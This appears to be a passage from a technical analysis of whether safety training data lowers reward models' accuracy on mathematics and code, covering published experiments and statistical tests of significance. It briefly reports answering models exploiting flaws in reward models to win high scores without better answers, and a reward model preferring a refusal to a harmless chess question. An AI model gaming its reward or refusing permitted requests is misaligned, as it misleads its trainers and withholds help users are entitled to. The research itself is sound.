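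The RM-Bench totals are just as hard to interpret. The overall score is the average of chat, mathematics, code and safety, so a fall of 0.8 means the four changes add up to −3.2. Mathematics and code could each have risen by 2 points while safety fell by 6 and chat by 1.2. *Think Twice* reports only benchmark totals for this ablation, so readers can't tell whether that happened or every category fell slightly.

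The finished models show that one reward model can score high on all three abilities. The next table compares their RM-Bench scores with those of two older scalar models that also had safety pairs in their training data. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Reward model | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 60.2 | 56.9 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 |
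| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | 94.1 | 77.0 | 92.7 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-14B | 92.6 | 79.8 | 93.7 |

The two BR-RM models score above 90% on both mathematics and safety, which would be impossible if the two abilities were strongly opposed. But they started from newer language models and write out their reasoning before judging, and either difference could explain most of their lead in mathematics. The table doesn't show whether safety data lowered their scores by a point or two, the size of loss at issue in the Eurus experiment.

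Adding safety data to an existing reward model gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison. When Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with a public 4-billion-parameter model in *ARES*, its accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench rose, while its scores on the chat and reasoning sections changed by less than 0.5%. The reasoning section has 1,431 pairs, so that is about seven pairs at most. To prevent a loss of other abilities, they also added general helpfulness pairs and examples against needless refusals, so the result supports a balanced mixture and shows less about what safety pairs would do alone. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) also describes a safety-focused reward model as competitive on reasoning, but it compares that model with other published ones, which differ in many ways besides safety data.

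One recent result supports this case only in part. Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model that learned mathematics, coding and safety together. When they added the safety pairs to the mathematics and coding pairs, its mathematics accuracy fell by 2.96 points, averaged over four sets of test pairs. On RewardBench, the model trained on all three kinds still scored 92.6% on mathematics and 93.8% on code, up from 86.6% and 86.8% before any reward-model training.

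### What a developer gives up without safety data

Even if safety data does reduce Eurus-RM-7B's reranking accuracy, leaving it out may be a bad tradeoff. Doing so raised reranking accuracy with 16 candidates by about 1 point but lowered accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs by 13 points. The two figures measure different things, so their sizes aren't directly comparable, but the 13 points of safety accuracy will usually matter more for a reward model that will help train a general assistant.

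A developer who wants only to rerank solutions to school mathematics problems can ignore a fall in safety accuracy, because none of the prompts is harmful. For that developer, even a one-point gain in reranking would be worth having.

The argument from separate prompts is weaker for code than for mathematics, because safety and correctness can both apply to the same coding prompt. If a user asks for a program that steals passwords, the candidate that works best is also the most harmful. A reward model trained only on correctness would rank it first, while one trained on safety should prefer a refusal. HumanEval and MBPP contain only harmless tasks, so they can show whether safety data makes reward models worse at reranking code, but not whether it helps them prefer refusals to harmful programs.

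## The case for training safety and reasoning judges separately

A developer can train one reward model to judge safety and another to judge solutions in mathematics and code, or have a program check the solutions instead. If joint training, rather than the safety data itself, reduces reasoning accuracy, separating the two should avoid the loss. Meta and DeepSeek both separated their safety judges from other reward signals, though neither did so to protect accuracy on mathematics and code. The best evidence that separation does protect this accuracy comes from Su and colleagues' work on generative reward models.

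### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety when it built the chat versions of Llama 2, its 2023 open language model. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) cites Bai and colleagues' finding that the two goals sometimes conflict. It argues that a single model has to learn both which answer is better and which prompts are adversarial, so using two models makes the task easier.

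The two models still shared much of their data. The safety model was trained on all of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and helpfulness data made up 10% of the mixture. The helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts of Meta's safety data and open-source data. Touvron and colleagues found that the 10% of helpfulness data especially improved the safety model's accuracy on pairs in which both answers were safe. These pairs made up 47% of Meta's safety data, so the safety model often had to judge quality as well as risk.

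With two models, the team could also give each its own loss. They added a term to the safety model's loss that trained the model to separate safe answers from unsafe ones, which raised the share of unsafe answers it caught from 73% to 90%.

The next table gives each model's pairwise accuracy, in percent, on both kinds of comparison.

| Test comparisons | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
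| Meta safety | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 74.7 | 71.0 |
| Meta helpfulness | 56.2 | 63.2 |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 55.4 | 72.0 |

Each model did better on its own subject, but the safety model trailed by 7 and 17 points on helpfulness, while the helpfulness model trailed by only 2 and 4 points on safety. The helpfulness model had trained on a broad mixture that included safety data, so its results suggest that joint training reduces accuracy only slightly. Touvron and colleagues didn't report results for a single model trained on all the data, which would have shown whether two models do better than one. They also didn't report accuracy on mathematics or code.

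During reinforcement learning, Meta combined the two scores, which ran from 0 to 1, with this rule:

score = safety score, if the prompt carries a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15; otherwise, helpfulness score.

Meta tagged prompts that might elicit unsafe answers. For other prompts, it used the 0.15 cutoff to catch unsafe answers. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the cutoff were unsafe, but the cutoff caught only 55% of all unsafe answers.

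With this rule, a safety model can change the ranking of solutions even if it had no influence on the helpfulness model's training. Suppose a user asks for a script that deletes old files. A correct script gets a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a faulty one gets 0.6, but the safety model misclassifies the correct script as sabotage and scores it 0.1. The correct script's final score is 0.1, so the faulty script ranks higher. To protect reranking, a developer has to keep safety pairs out of the helpfulness model's training and safety scores out of the choice between solutions.

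### Rule-based checks in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, kept safety preferences out of the scoring of mathematics and code when it trained its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a program checked the answers. For mathematics, it compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it ran the submission against a set of test cases.

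DeepSeek used learned reward models only for general prompts, so its safety model never scored a solution to a mathematics or coding problem. It trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs, none of them about reasoning questions. An earlier DeepSeek model labelled the pairs, judging each one four times with the answers in random positions, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It trained a separate safety model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe. Every general prompt came from either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and its dataset determined which model scored the answer.

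DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding a learned judge of solutions were unrelated to safety data. Its researchers had seen answering models exploit flaws in learned reward models during long training runs, getting high scores without giving better answers. Retraining the reward models would also have required more computation and complicated the process. The researchers were wary of learned scores even for general prompts, and used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. R1's success shows that a developer can train a strong reasoning model without a learned judge of solutions, but it provides little evidence about whether safety data would have harmed such a judge.

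Rule-based checks also apply to fewer tasks than reward models. They need a reference answer or a set of tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. For some later training data, it had a language model compare answers with the references instead.

Rule-based checks can replace a reward model much more easily in training than in reranking. The checks need a reference answer, and a developer who already has one doesn't need to choose among candidates. Code is a partial exception, because a user may supply tests that rule out some candidates, but the ones that pass still need ranking. For reranking, the equivalent of DeepSeek's approach is a reward model trained on checked solutions and no safety pairs, much like the version of Eurus-RM-7B trained without them.

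### Separate labels for the same pair

Developers can also separate safety from helpfulness when they label the data. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) released 166,800 preference labels for answers to potentially harmful questions in *PKU-SAFERLHF*. For part of the dataset, annotators compared the same two answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In one example, a user asks how to get the most effective poisons, and the answer that complies wins on helpfulness while the refusal wins on harmlessness.

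A single scalar reward model can't learn both labels. If *d* is the compliant answer's score minus the refusal's, the two labels together give a Bradley-Terry loss of

−log sigmoid(d) − log sigmoid(−d).

This loss is lowest at *d* = 0, where the model has no preference between the answers. Two separate models can each learn a clear preference. Ji and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a "cost model" on the harmlessness labels. The cost model scores harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below zero. They then trained answering models to earn a high reward while keeping the cost low.

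For comparison, the same answering models were also trained on single labels, which annotators chose by weighing helpfulness and harmlessness together. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the trained model's answer beat the original model's.

| Original model | Helpfulness, single label | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, single label | Harmlessness, separate labels |
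|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3 | 87.4 | 88.6 | 94.0 |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 86.8 | 92.5 |

Separate labels gave better results in all six comparisons, but the training method also changed, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports a similar result for an answering model that reasons before it replies. Using separate rewards for safety and helpfulness balanced avoiding harm and avoiding needless refusals better than using one preference model for all prompts.

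These results are a good reason to train the judges separately for harmful requests, where the two labels often disagree, but not for ordinary mathematics problems, where neither solution is dangerous.

### Adding safety to a mathematics and code judge

Su and colleagues directly tested joint training on mathematics and code. They used reinforcement learning to train a generative reward model from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a language model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. For each pair of responses, the model writes several critiques, and training makes the ones that reach the correct verdict more likely.

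The full training set had 25,000 mathematics pairs, 24,201 code pairs and 24,885 safety pairs. Safety therefore made up about a third of the data, compared with 0.4% for Eurus-RM-7B. If safety data harms reasoning in proportion to its amount, the effect should be much easier to see here. The safety pairs also included examples that discourage needless refusals, which UltraSafety lacked.

Su and colleagues expanded the training data from mathematics alone to mathematics and code, and then to all three subjects. They compared this joint training, which they call Mix-RL, with their own method, RM-OPD. They also trained a specialist for each subject. Each figure in the table is the average accuracy, in percent, on four sets of test pairs.

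| Training data | Method | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 73.70 | 62.93 | 59.91 |
| One subject each | Three specialists | 86.91 | 74.05 | 76.38 |
| Mathematics | Joint training | 83.87 | 68.57 | 56.25 |
| Mathematics and code | Joint training | 84.71 | 70.50 | 55.73 |
| Mathematics, code and safety | Joint training | 81.76 | 71.75 | 75.15 |
| Mathematics | RM-OPD | 84.10 | 68.91 | 56.14 |
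| Mathematics and code | RM-OPD | 86.99 | 71.53 | 58.00 |
| Mathematics, code and safety | RM-OPD | 86.02 | 73.85 | 78.60 |

With joint training, mathematics accuracy fell 3 points after safety data was added, while safety rose 19 points and code rose 1.25 points. Su and colleagues attribute the loss in mathematics to interference between the subjects, but they don't explain why code didn't also get worse. As in the Eurus experiment, the results don't show a general loss in reasoning.

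### Distilling specialists into one model

RM-OPD stands for "reward modeling via on-policy distillation". Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. "On-policy" means the student is trained on text it generated itself, not on the teacher's text.

The method begins with the three specialists. The student starts from the same language model as they did, writes a critique of a pair, and passes it to the specialist for that subject. The specialist doesn't write a critique of its own. It calculates how likely it would have been to write each successive token (a word or part of a word), and training compares this with the student's own probability:

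signal = log(specialist's probability) − log(student's probability).

Suppose the student gives the word "incorrect" a probability of 0.2 at some point in its critique, and the specialist gives it 0.6. The signal is ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1, so training makes the word more likely. If the specialist's probability were 0.05, the signal would be about −1.4 and training would make the word less likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the whole critique one reward for its verdict, so a critique that reaches the right verdict by luck can earn the same reward as a sound one.

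Su and colleagues added two refinements. They reweighted the loss so that each subject contributed equally, because mathematics critiques are long and supplied 63% of the tokens, compared with 22% for code and 15% for safety. Without this reweighting, code accuracy fell by 3.4 points and safety accuracy by 2.5, while mathematics accuracy barely changed. They also gave the specialists written criteria that the student never saw. The mathematics criteria require the judge to solve the problem first, and the safety criteria state that refusing isn't automatically safer. Adding these criteria raised average accuracy by 1.7 points.

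With RM-OPD, adding safety lowered the mathematics score by only 0.97 points, and the finished model outscored the jointly trained one on all three subjects. This result is the strongest support for the view that the training method causes the loss. It also supports the opposing case that one reward model can learn everything. The student is a single 7-billion-parameter model that trains on all three subjects together, so a model of that size can evidently learn both safety and mathematics.

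However, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of separate training, because RM-OPD also gives feedback on every token, weights the subjects equally and uses written criteria. Su and colleagues didn't report a test that kept these refinements but distilled the student from a single teacher trained jointly on all three subjects. That test would have shown how much the separate specialists contributed.

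### Did safety data cause the fall in mathematics?

The table gives a reason to doubt that safety data caused the 3-point fall. The mathematics specialist scored 86.91%, but the "joint" model trained only on mathematics scored 83.87%. Both started from the same language model and learned from mathematics pairs by the same kind of reinforcement learning, so they should have scored about the same. The unexplained gap of 3.04 points is slightly larger than the loss attributed to safety. With RM-OPD, adding code raised mathematics accuracy by 2.89 points, a change of about the same size that didn't involve safety. Su and colleagues reported no repeated runs or error bars to show how much of this variation is due to chance.

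On RewardBench, one of the four mathematics tests, adding code to joint training lowered mathematics accuracy by 2.46 points (11 of 447 pairs), and adding safety lowered it by a further 1.34 points (6 pairs). Code therefore lowered accuracy more than safety did on this test, although Su and colleagues describe adding code as relatively benign because the four-test average rose.

The average gives each test equal weight regardless of size. RM-Bench has 4,761 mathematics items by Su and colleagues' count, RewardBench 2 has 183 and JudgeBench has 90. A 2.95-point fall in the average is a total fall of 11.8 points across the four tests, of which RewardBench accounts for 1.34. Nine or ten more wrong verdicts on JudgeBench would account for the rest. Su and colleagues didn't publish the separate scores for the model trained on mathematics and code, so readers can't tell whether the loss was spread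 across the tests or concentrated in a small one.

Safety data may also have lowered mathematics accuracy by displacing mathematics data. If every joint run had the same number of training steps, adding safety would have cut the share of mathematics from about a half to a third. Su and colleagues report a limit of 1,000 steps of 128 prompts each for the distilled models, but they don't give a figure for the joint runs. If the joint runs reached that same limit, the model would have seen about 64,000 mathematics prompts in the two-subject run and 43,000 in the three-subject run, counting repeats.

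Dilution doesn't explain the whole pattern. Adding code would have halved the share of mathematics, but average mathematics accuracy rose by 0.84 points. Adding safety would have cut the share of code by a third, but code accuracy also rose. Su and colleagues report that the jointly trained model's accuracy on RM-Bench mathematics levelled off below the specialist's, so more training might not have closed the gap. A fair test of dilution would keep the number of mathematics examples fixed and replace the safety pairs with the same number of unrelated pairs.

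The two reasoning errors that Su and colleagues chose as examples don't look like the result of excessive caution either. One problem asks for (r/s)³ when 1/(r + s) = 1/r + 1/s. The equation reduces to r² + rs + s² = 0, so the answer is 1. The wrong solution treats the left side as (r + s)², which would need 2rs instead of rs, and gets −1. The jointly trained model preferred the wrong solution because it was more concise. It made the same mistake on a coding problem, choosing a shorter program that failed the first example in the prompt. On a safety prompt, by contrast, it preferred a refusal when a user asked how to "destroy" an opponent at chess. Three selected examples can't establish a cause, but the two reasoning errors suggest that the model had not learned to check the work.

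The 3-point loss, even if real, is in pairwise accuracy, which measures how well a model chooses between two answers. Choosing among 16 candidates this way takes at least 15 comparisons, and Su and colleagues didn't test that. Their closest test was RewardBench 2, where they counted a mathematics problem as correct only if the model preferred the right answer to each of three wrong ones. The fully trained RM-OPD model succeeded on 79.2% of these problems and the jointly trained model on 74.3%, a difference of nine problems out of 183. That result supports RM-OPD as a way to train a better judge, but both models had learned from safety data, so it doesn't measure the effect of safety data on accuracy.

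### Joint training without safety data

If joint training causes the loss, mixing other subjects should cause a similar one. When Su and colleagues started from a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their mathematics specialist averaged 73.7% on the same four tests and their jointly trained model averaged 63.9%. The joint model learned both code and safety, so the 10-point gap can't be attributed to either one.

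Two studies of answering models found that training on several subjects together reduced performance, even without safety data. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, chat and instruction following, either separately or together. The jointly trained model did clearly worse than the separately trained ones on every subject except code, where the gap was smaller. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found a similar result for mathematics and chat. Even when 90% of the data was mathematics, the mixed model did worse at mathematics than one trained only on mathematics. That mixture removes little of the mathematics training, so dilution is unlikely to explain that loss.

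These studies make it plausible that safety data, like data from any other subject, can interfere with mathematics. But writing solutions is a different task from judging them, and in the Eurus experiment, chat data made the reward model much better at choosing code. Mixing subjects can evidently help or hurt, depending on the model and the task.

Changing the training prompts may reduce the conflict between safety and helpfulness better than separating the judges. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, attribute the conflict to prompts that call for only one of the two. On purely harmful prompts, over 30% of their model's answers got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling more answers didn't help. They rewrote such prompts to include a second, complementary request, so that a good answer had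 to be both safe and useful. This raised the average reward by 4.6% when they trained an answering model on all goals at once.

Mixing also worked better in the baseline experiments, which used the original prompts. An answering model trained on safety and helpfulness data together gave more helpful answers than the starting model 54% of the time, compared with 40% for a model trained on the two kinds of data one after the other. Both gave harmless answers more than 99% of the time. A developer who wants to keep the data separate should therefore train separate models instead of training one model in stages.

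### What separation costs

Two reward models take more memory and computation than one. RM-OPD uses only one model, the student, once training is finished, but the developer first has to train three specialists. The method also requires the specialists' token probabilities, which rules out commercial models that return only text. In the current version, the specialists must also use the same tokenizer as the student.

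Narrow training can also remove useful data, such as the helpfulness pairs that improved Meta's safety model or the chat pairs that improved Eurus-RM-7B.

Separate models also need a rule for deciding which one judges each prompt. DeepSeek could use the dataset a prompt came from, as Su and colleagues did during training, but a user's prompt has no such label. In Su and colleagues' results, the safety specialist scored 76.38% on safety pairs, the jointly trained model 75.15% and the model trained only on mathematics 56.25%. Sending safety prompts to the safety specialist therefore gains 1.23 points over the joint model, while sending them to the mathematics model loses 18.9. Separation improves safety accuracy only if fewer than about 6% of safety prompts go to the mathematics model (the 1.23-point gain divided by the 20.13-point gap between the two specialists).

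A developer who only reranks mathematics solutions doesn't need a rule for choosing which judge scores each prompt. The choice is hardest for prompts that are both technical and risky, such as a request for a program that scans a network for weaknesses. Su and colleagues acknowledge that sending such a prompt to a single specialist judge may leave out criteria that matter. A code specialist might give a high score to a dangerous program, while a safety specialist might give a high score to a program that doesn't work.

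For these prompts, a developer can score the candidates with both models, discard those that the safety model rates as dangerous, and rank the rest with the code model. The safety score then can't change the order of the remaining programs. This filter is only as good as the safety model's cutoff, and a cutoff like Meta's would let through 45% of unsafe answers. A stricter cutoff would catch more of them but also discard more harmless programs, some of them correct.

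## Whether the measured loss is larger than chance

Leaving out safety data or training separate judges is worthwhile only if safety data causes a real loss. In the Eurus experiment, the 3.6-point gap on HumanEval with 16 candidates is a difference of only six problems out of 164. The reward model trained with safety pairs picked a correct program for 77 problems, and the one trained without them did so for 83.

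Chance could produce a gap of six in two ways. The test might happen to contain a few problems or candidate programs that suit one reward model better. Random choices in training might also have made the two reward models differ for reasons unrelated to safety. Yuan and colleagues didn't publish problem-by-problem results, so readers can judge the role of chance only from the published scores.

### Counting only the disagreements

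The crudest check treats the two HumanEval scores as if they came from separate sets of problems. Each score then has a standard error, or typical chance error, of about 3.9 points. The gap between them has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 3.6 points.

This check overstates the uncertainty, because both reward models chose from the same candidates for the same problems. If the answering model never solved a problem, both reward models fail on it, so that problem can't help show which is better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends comparing two models problem by problem. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), such pairing can detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

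The standard paired test for right-or-wrong results is McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) use to compare language models in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. The test excludes every problem that both models get right or both get wrong. If neither model is better, each is equally likely to win each remaining problem. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, in which one method wins eight, the other wins one and they tie on eleven. The nine disagreements give a p-value of 0.04.

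On HumanEval, a gap of six fixes the difference between the two models' wins but not the number of disagreements. These are some of the possibilities:

| Disagreements | Only the model without safety pairs is right | Only the model with safety pairs is right | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 13 | 7 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 23 | 17 | 0.43 |

The gap is significant only if the model trained with safety pairs got no problems right that the other model got wrong. That seems unlikely, because reward models of similar accuracy often choose different answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on the same preference data, starting from language models that differed only in the random seed used to pretrain them. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices. Given 16 candidate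 answers, two such reward models chose different ones more than half the time, on both summaries and chat.

The two Eurus reward models started from the same language model, so they probably agreed more often than that. Two different choices can also both be right or both be wrong. Suppose the models chose different programs for 40% of the HumanEval problems, and exactly one of the two programs was correct in 30% of those cases. Then only one model would be right on about 20 problems, and p would be about 0.26.

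### The other three test sets

GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so its 1.4-point gap with 16 candidates is about 18 problems. If the models disagreed on 10% of the problems, or 132, the split was 75 to 57. For larger numbers like these, McNemar's test squares the difference and divides by the number of disagreements. That gives 18²/132, or about 2.5, and a p of about 0.12. With disagreement on 5% of the problems, p would be about 0.03, and with 20%, about 0.27. GSM8K could provide better evidence of a loss than HumanEval, but only if the two models rarely disagreed.

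On MATH, the gap of 0.2 points is about 10 problems if the team used the full test set of 5,000. Even if the models disagreed on only 2% of the problems, p would be about 0.32.

The apparent harm to coding comes from looking at HumanEval alone, because the MBPP results favor the model trained with safety pairs. With 16 candidates, that model led by 1.0 point on MBPP, or four problems if the test had 399, which fits the published percentages. With eight candidates it led by eight problems, more than the largest gap on HumanEval. Across the 563 problems in both tests, removing the safety pairs gained two problems with two candidates, lost four with four, lost five with eight and gained two with 16.

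Picking the most striking of several results also makes a chance finding more likely. A simple correction for testing four datasets multiplies each p-value by four, which would raise even the best case on HumanEval from 0.03 to about 0.13. Such corrections often matter. *evalci* (2026), a paper introducing a program for comparing language models, re-analysed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction.

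### How many problems a test needs

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that safety data is harmless, because the test may be too small to detect the harm. Miller gives a formula for the number of problems needed. When each model makes one choice per problem and the choice is right or wrong, the formula is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²,

where *d* is the share of problems on which the models disagree and δ is the true difference in accuracy. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The share *d* appears because the difference between the two models' results is 1 or −1 on a problem where they disagree and 0 elsewhere, so its variance is close to *d*.

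Detecting a one-point difference takes about 7,800 problems (7.84 × 0.10 / 0.01²) if the models disagree on 10% of them. Halving the disagreement rate halves this number, while halving the difference quadruples it.

The next table shows the smallest true difference that each test would detect with 80% power, calculated by using the formula in reverse and again assuming 10% disagreement. A positive change means the model without safety pairs did better with 16 candidates.

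| Test set | Problems | Change in problems solved | Change in points | Smallest detectable difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | +6 | +3.6 | 6.9 |
| MBPP | 399 | −4 | −1.0 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | +18 | +1.4 | 2.4 |
| MATH | 5,000 | about +10 | +0.2 | 1.3 |

Every observed change is smaller than the difference its test could reliably detect. Combining all four tests gives a net gain of about 30 problems out of roughly 6,900, with a p-value of about 0.25, assuming the same disagreement rate. The results are compatible with no loss and with a loss of about a point, which some developers would want to avoid.

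Small tests also overestimate the effects they detect, as Card and colleagues point out. With 20 disagreements on HumanEval, a significant result needs a split of at least 15 to 5, which is a gap of 6.1 points. If the true loss were one point, any significant result would overestimate it about sixfold.

### Why 11 wins out of 16 is weak evidence

Removing the safety pairs produced 11 wins and four losses. Even if all the comparisons were independent and wins and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 12% of the time.

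The comparisons are far from independent, because the four on each test set share the same problems and the same two reward models. If the safety-trained model overrates a wrong program, it can lose a point for choosing that program with four candidates and again with eight and 16. Miller warns against counting related results separately and recommends grouping them before calculating the standard error. In his analysis of two tests with related questions and one with translated questions, grouping made the standard error up to three times as large.

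If we count each test set once, by its average change, removing the safety pairs improved results on three sets and worsened them on one. Four coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 62.5% of the time.

### The random-pick scores as a warning

Picking a candidate at random should score about the same however many candidates there are, but Yuan and colleagues' random-pick scores vary on GSM8K, as they did on MATH. With 2, 4, 8 and 16 candidates, they were 45.0%, 43.1%, 44.5% and 40.2%. This 4.8-point range is larger than any gap between the reward models with and without safety pairs.

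Luck in the random picks probably can't explain the full range of random-pick scores. With two candidates, pass@2 was 54.9%, which implies that exactly one answer was correct on about 20% of the problems. The difference between two random-pick scores should therefore have a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the observed range is about four times that. The team may have generated the candidates for different values of N under different conditions, but the paper doesn't explain the variation.

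The range is only a rough guide to the noise in the safety comparison. At each N, both reward models presumably chose from the same candidates, so an unusually poor set would lower both scores and change the gap between them little. They also probably chose the same answer on many problems, unlike two random picks. The drift matters more when comparing different values of N, as with the widening gap on HumanEval and GSM8K, because the quality of the candidates may have changed along with their number.

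The random-pick scores understate the noise in one respect. They involve no reward model, so they don't measure how much retraining a reward model would change its choices.

### Variation between training runs

If Yuan and colleagues released every choice the two reward models made, and McNemar's test gave a very small p-value, that would show that the models differ in accuracy, but not that the safety pairs caused the difference.

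A scalar reward model's new scoring layer usually starts with random values, and its training pairs are shuffled randomly. Both can slightly change the final weights. Removing 3,000 pairs also changes which pairs appear together in later batches, even if the seed stays the same. With one run per condition, the effect of the safety pairs' content cannot be separated from these other effects.

Malik and colleagues provide the closest measurement of chance variation in reranking. They report two pairs of reward models with the same starting model, data, learning rate and number of passes through the data. The table doesn't show how the models within each pair differ, but the team trained with several seeds, so the seed is the likely difference. When the models chose among 16 candidates, their scores averaged over seven tests were 53.6 and 53.0 in one pair, and 56.4 and 55.7 in the other. Removing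 the Eurus safety pairs changed the average over four tests by about 1 point, not much more than these gaps of 0.6 and 0.7. Gaps on a single test are probably larger, because averaging cancels out some of the variation.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each combination of task and model size, using five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. On test data similar to the training data, the standard deviation in pairwise accuracy was only 0.3 to 1.2 points. Despite their similar accuracy, the models often chose different answers from one another in reranking.

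The spread can be much larger on a subject that the training data didn't cover. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* describes 54 small reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data or both, with three seeds for each setup. The standard deviation was mostly below about 1 point on comparisons similar to the training data, but roughly 3 to 12 points on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters and no dedicated mathematics training, so Eurus-RM-7B should be considerably more stable. Still, a developer can't assume that the variation measured on chat also applies to mathematics.

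If the standard deviation between runs were 1 point, the difference between two runs on identical data would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The two runs would then differ by at least 1 point almost half the time, and by at least 3.6 points about 1% of the time. If the standard deviation between runs were 2 points, which is plausible for a test as small as HumanEval, they would differ by at least 3.6 points about 20% of the time. No one has published the standard deviation between runs for the Eurus setup.

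### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would train several reward models at each of several percentages of safety data, such as 0%, 0.4%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The 0.4% level would match the Eurus mixture, and the higher levels would show whether any loss grows with the amount of safety data. The number of reasoning and chat pairs should stay fixed. With 80,000 of those, the 20% level requires 20,000 safety pairs. These should include pairs that favor answering over needless refusal, as well as pairs involving harmful requests.

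To rule out dilution, each share of safety data needs a control with the same number of extra pairs on an unrelated subject, such as translation. If accuracy fell as much with translation pairs as with safety pairs, the content of the safety data wouldn't be the cause. If it fell only with safety pairs, and fell further as their share rose, chance and dilution would both be poor explanations.

The number of runs matters as much as the number of problems. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, detecting a one-point difference between two conditions takes about 16 runs of each, even with unlimited test problems. If it is 0.5 points, about four or five runs of each are enough. A pilot with a few seeds and no safety data would show which figure is closer. Fitting a trend across all the shares of safety data would also use the runs more efficiently than comparing conditions two at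 a time. A well-funded research group could do the required number of runs, since Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models for their benchmark study, most with about 8 billion parameters or fewer.

For reranking, the experiment should use at least about 7,800 problems and current answering models. HumanEval and GSM8K are now too easy. In 2025, Malik and colleagues found that several strong answering models got too many of their 16 attempts right for the reward model's choice to matter much, so they switched to a weaker answering model. Harder problems would also solve this, without making the results less relevant to current systems. If every candidate answer to a problem is right, or every one is wrong, the two reward models can't differ in whether they choose a correct answer. Researchers can leave such problems out of the paired test without losing information about which reward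 model is better.

Repeating the measurement with larger candidate sets, such as 64 or 256, would show whether the loss grows with N. Researchers should choose one value of N for the main result in advance, so that they can't pick the value with the most striking result afterwards. Drawing several separate sets of candidates for each problem and averaging the results would reduce the noise further. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

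The experiment should also be able to show that a loss is negligible. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two checks for this, both adapted from an earlier study. The first compares two samples from the same model, so any apparent effect must be noise. Here, researchers could compare reward models trained on the same data with different seeds. The second is an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference falls within limits set in advance. If two models are equally accurate but disagree on 10% of problems, the test needs about 8,600 problems to have an 80% chance of showing that the difference is less than one point in either direction. The earlier study also included changes with known effects, to confirm that the method could detect them. Removing the chat pairs could be the known change for code, since it lowered MBPP accuracy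 by 7.6 points in the Eurus experiment.

Part of the question can be answered without new training. If Yuan and colleagues still have the answers that the two reward models chose and publish them, anyone could count the disagreements on each test and run the paired test.

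## Whether reward-model benchmarks predict reranking accuracy

Yuan and colleagues also tested the Eurus reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled answer pairs introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). Removing the safety pairs from the training data lowered accuracy on RewardBench's Reasoning section, which covers code and mathematics, from 87.0% to 81.7%. The Safety score also fell, as did the Auto-J Eval scores for code and mathematics in the April 2024 version of Yuan and colleagues' paper. Judged by these benchmarks alone, safety data appears to make a reward model better at code and mathematics, but removing it raised accuracy in most of the reranking comparisons.

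Yuan and colleagues appear to have swapped two averages in their published table. The model trained without safety pairs has RewardBench scores of 96.5, 66.2, 67.7 and 81.7, which average 78.0, but the table gives 73.3. The next row, for the model trained without chat data as well, gives 78.0, although its scores average 73.3. The printed averages therefore suggest that removing the chat data raised the average by 4.7 points, when it lowered it by that amount. With the correct figure, removing the safety pairs lowered the average from 82.4 to 78.0, and the Safety section accounts for three quarters of that fall.

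### The same reward models on both measures

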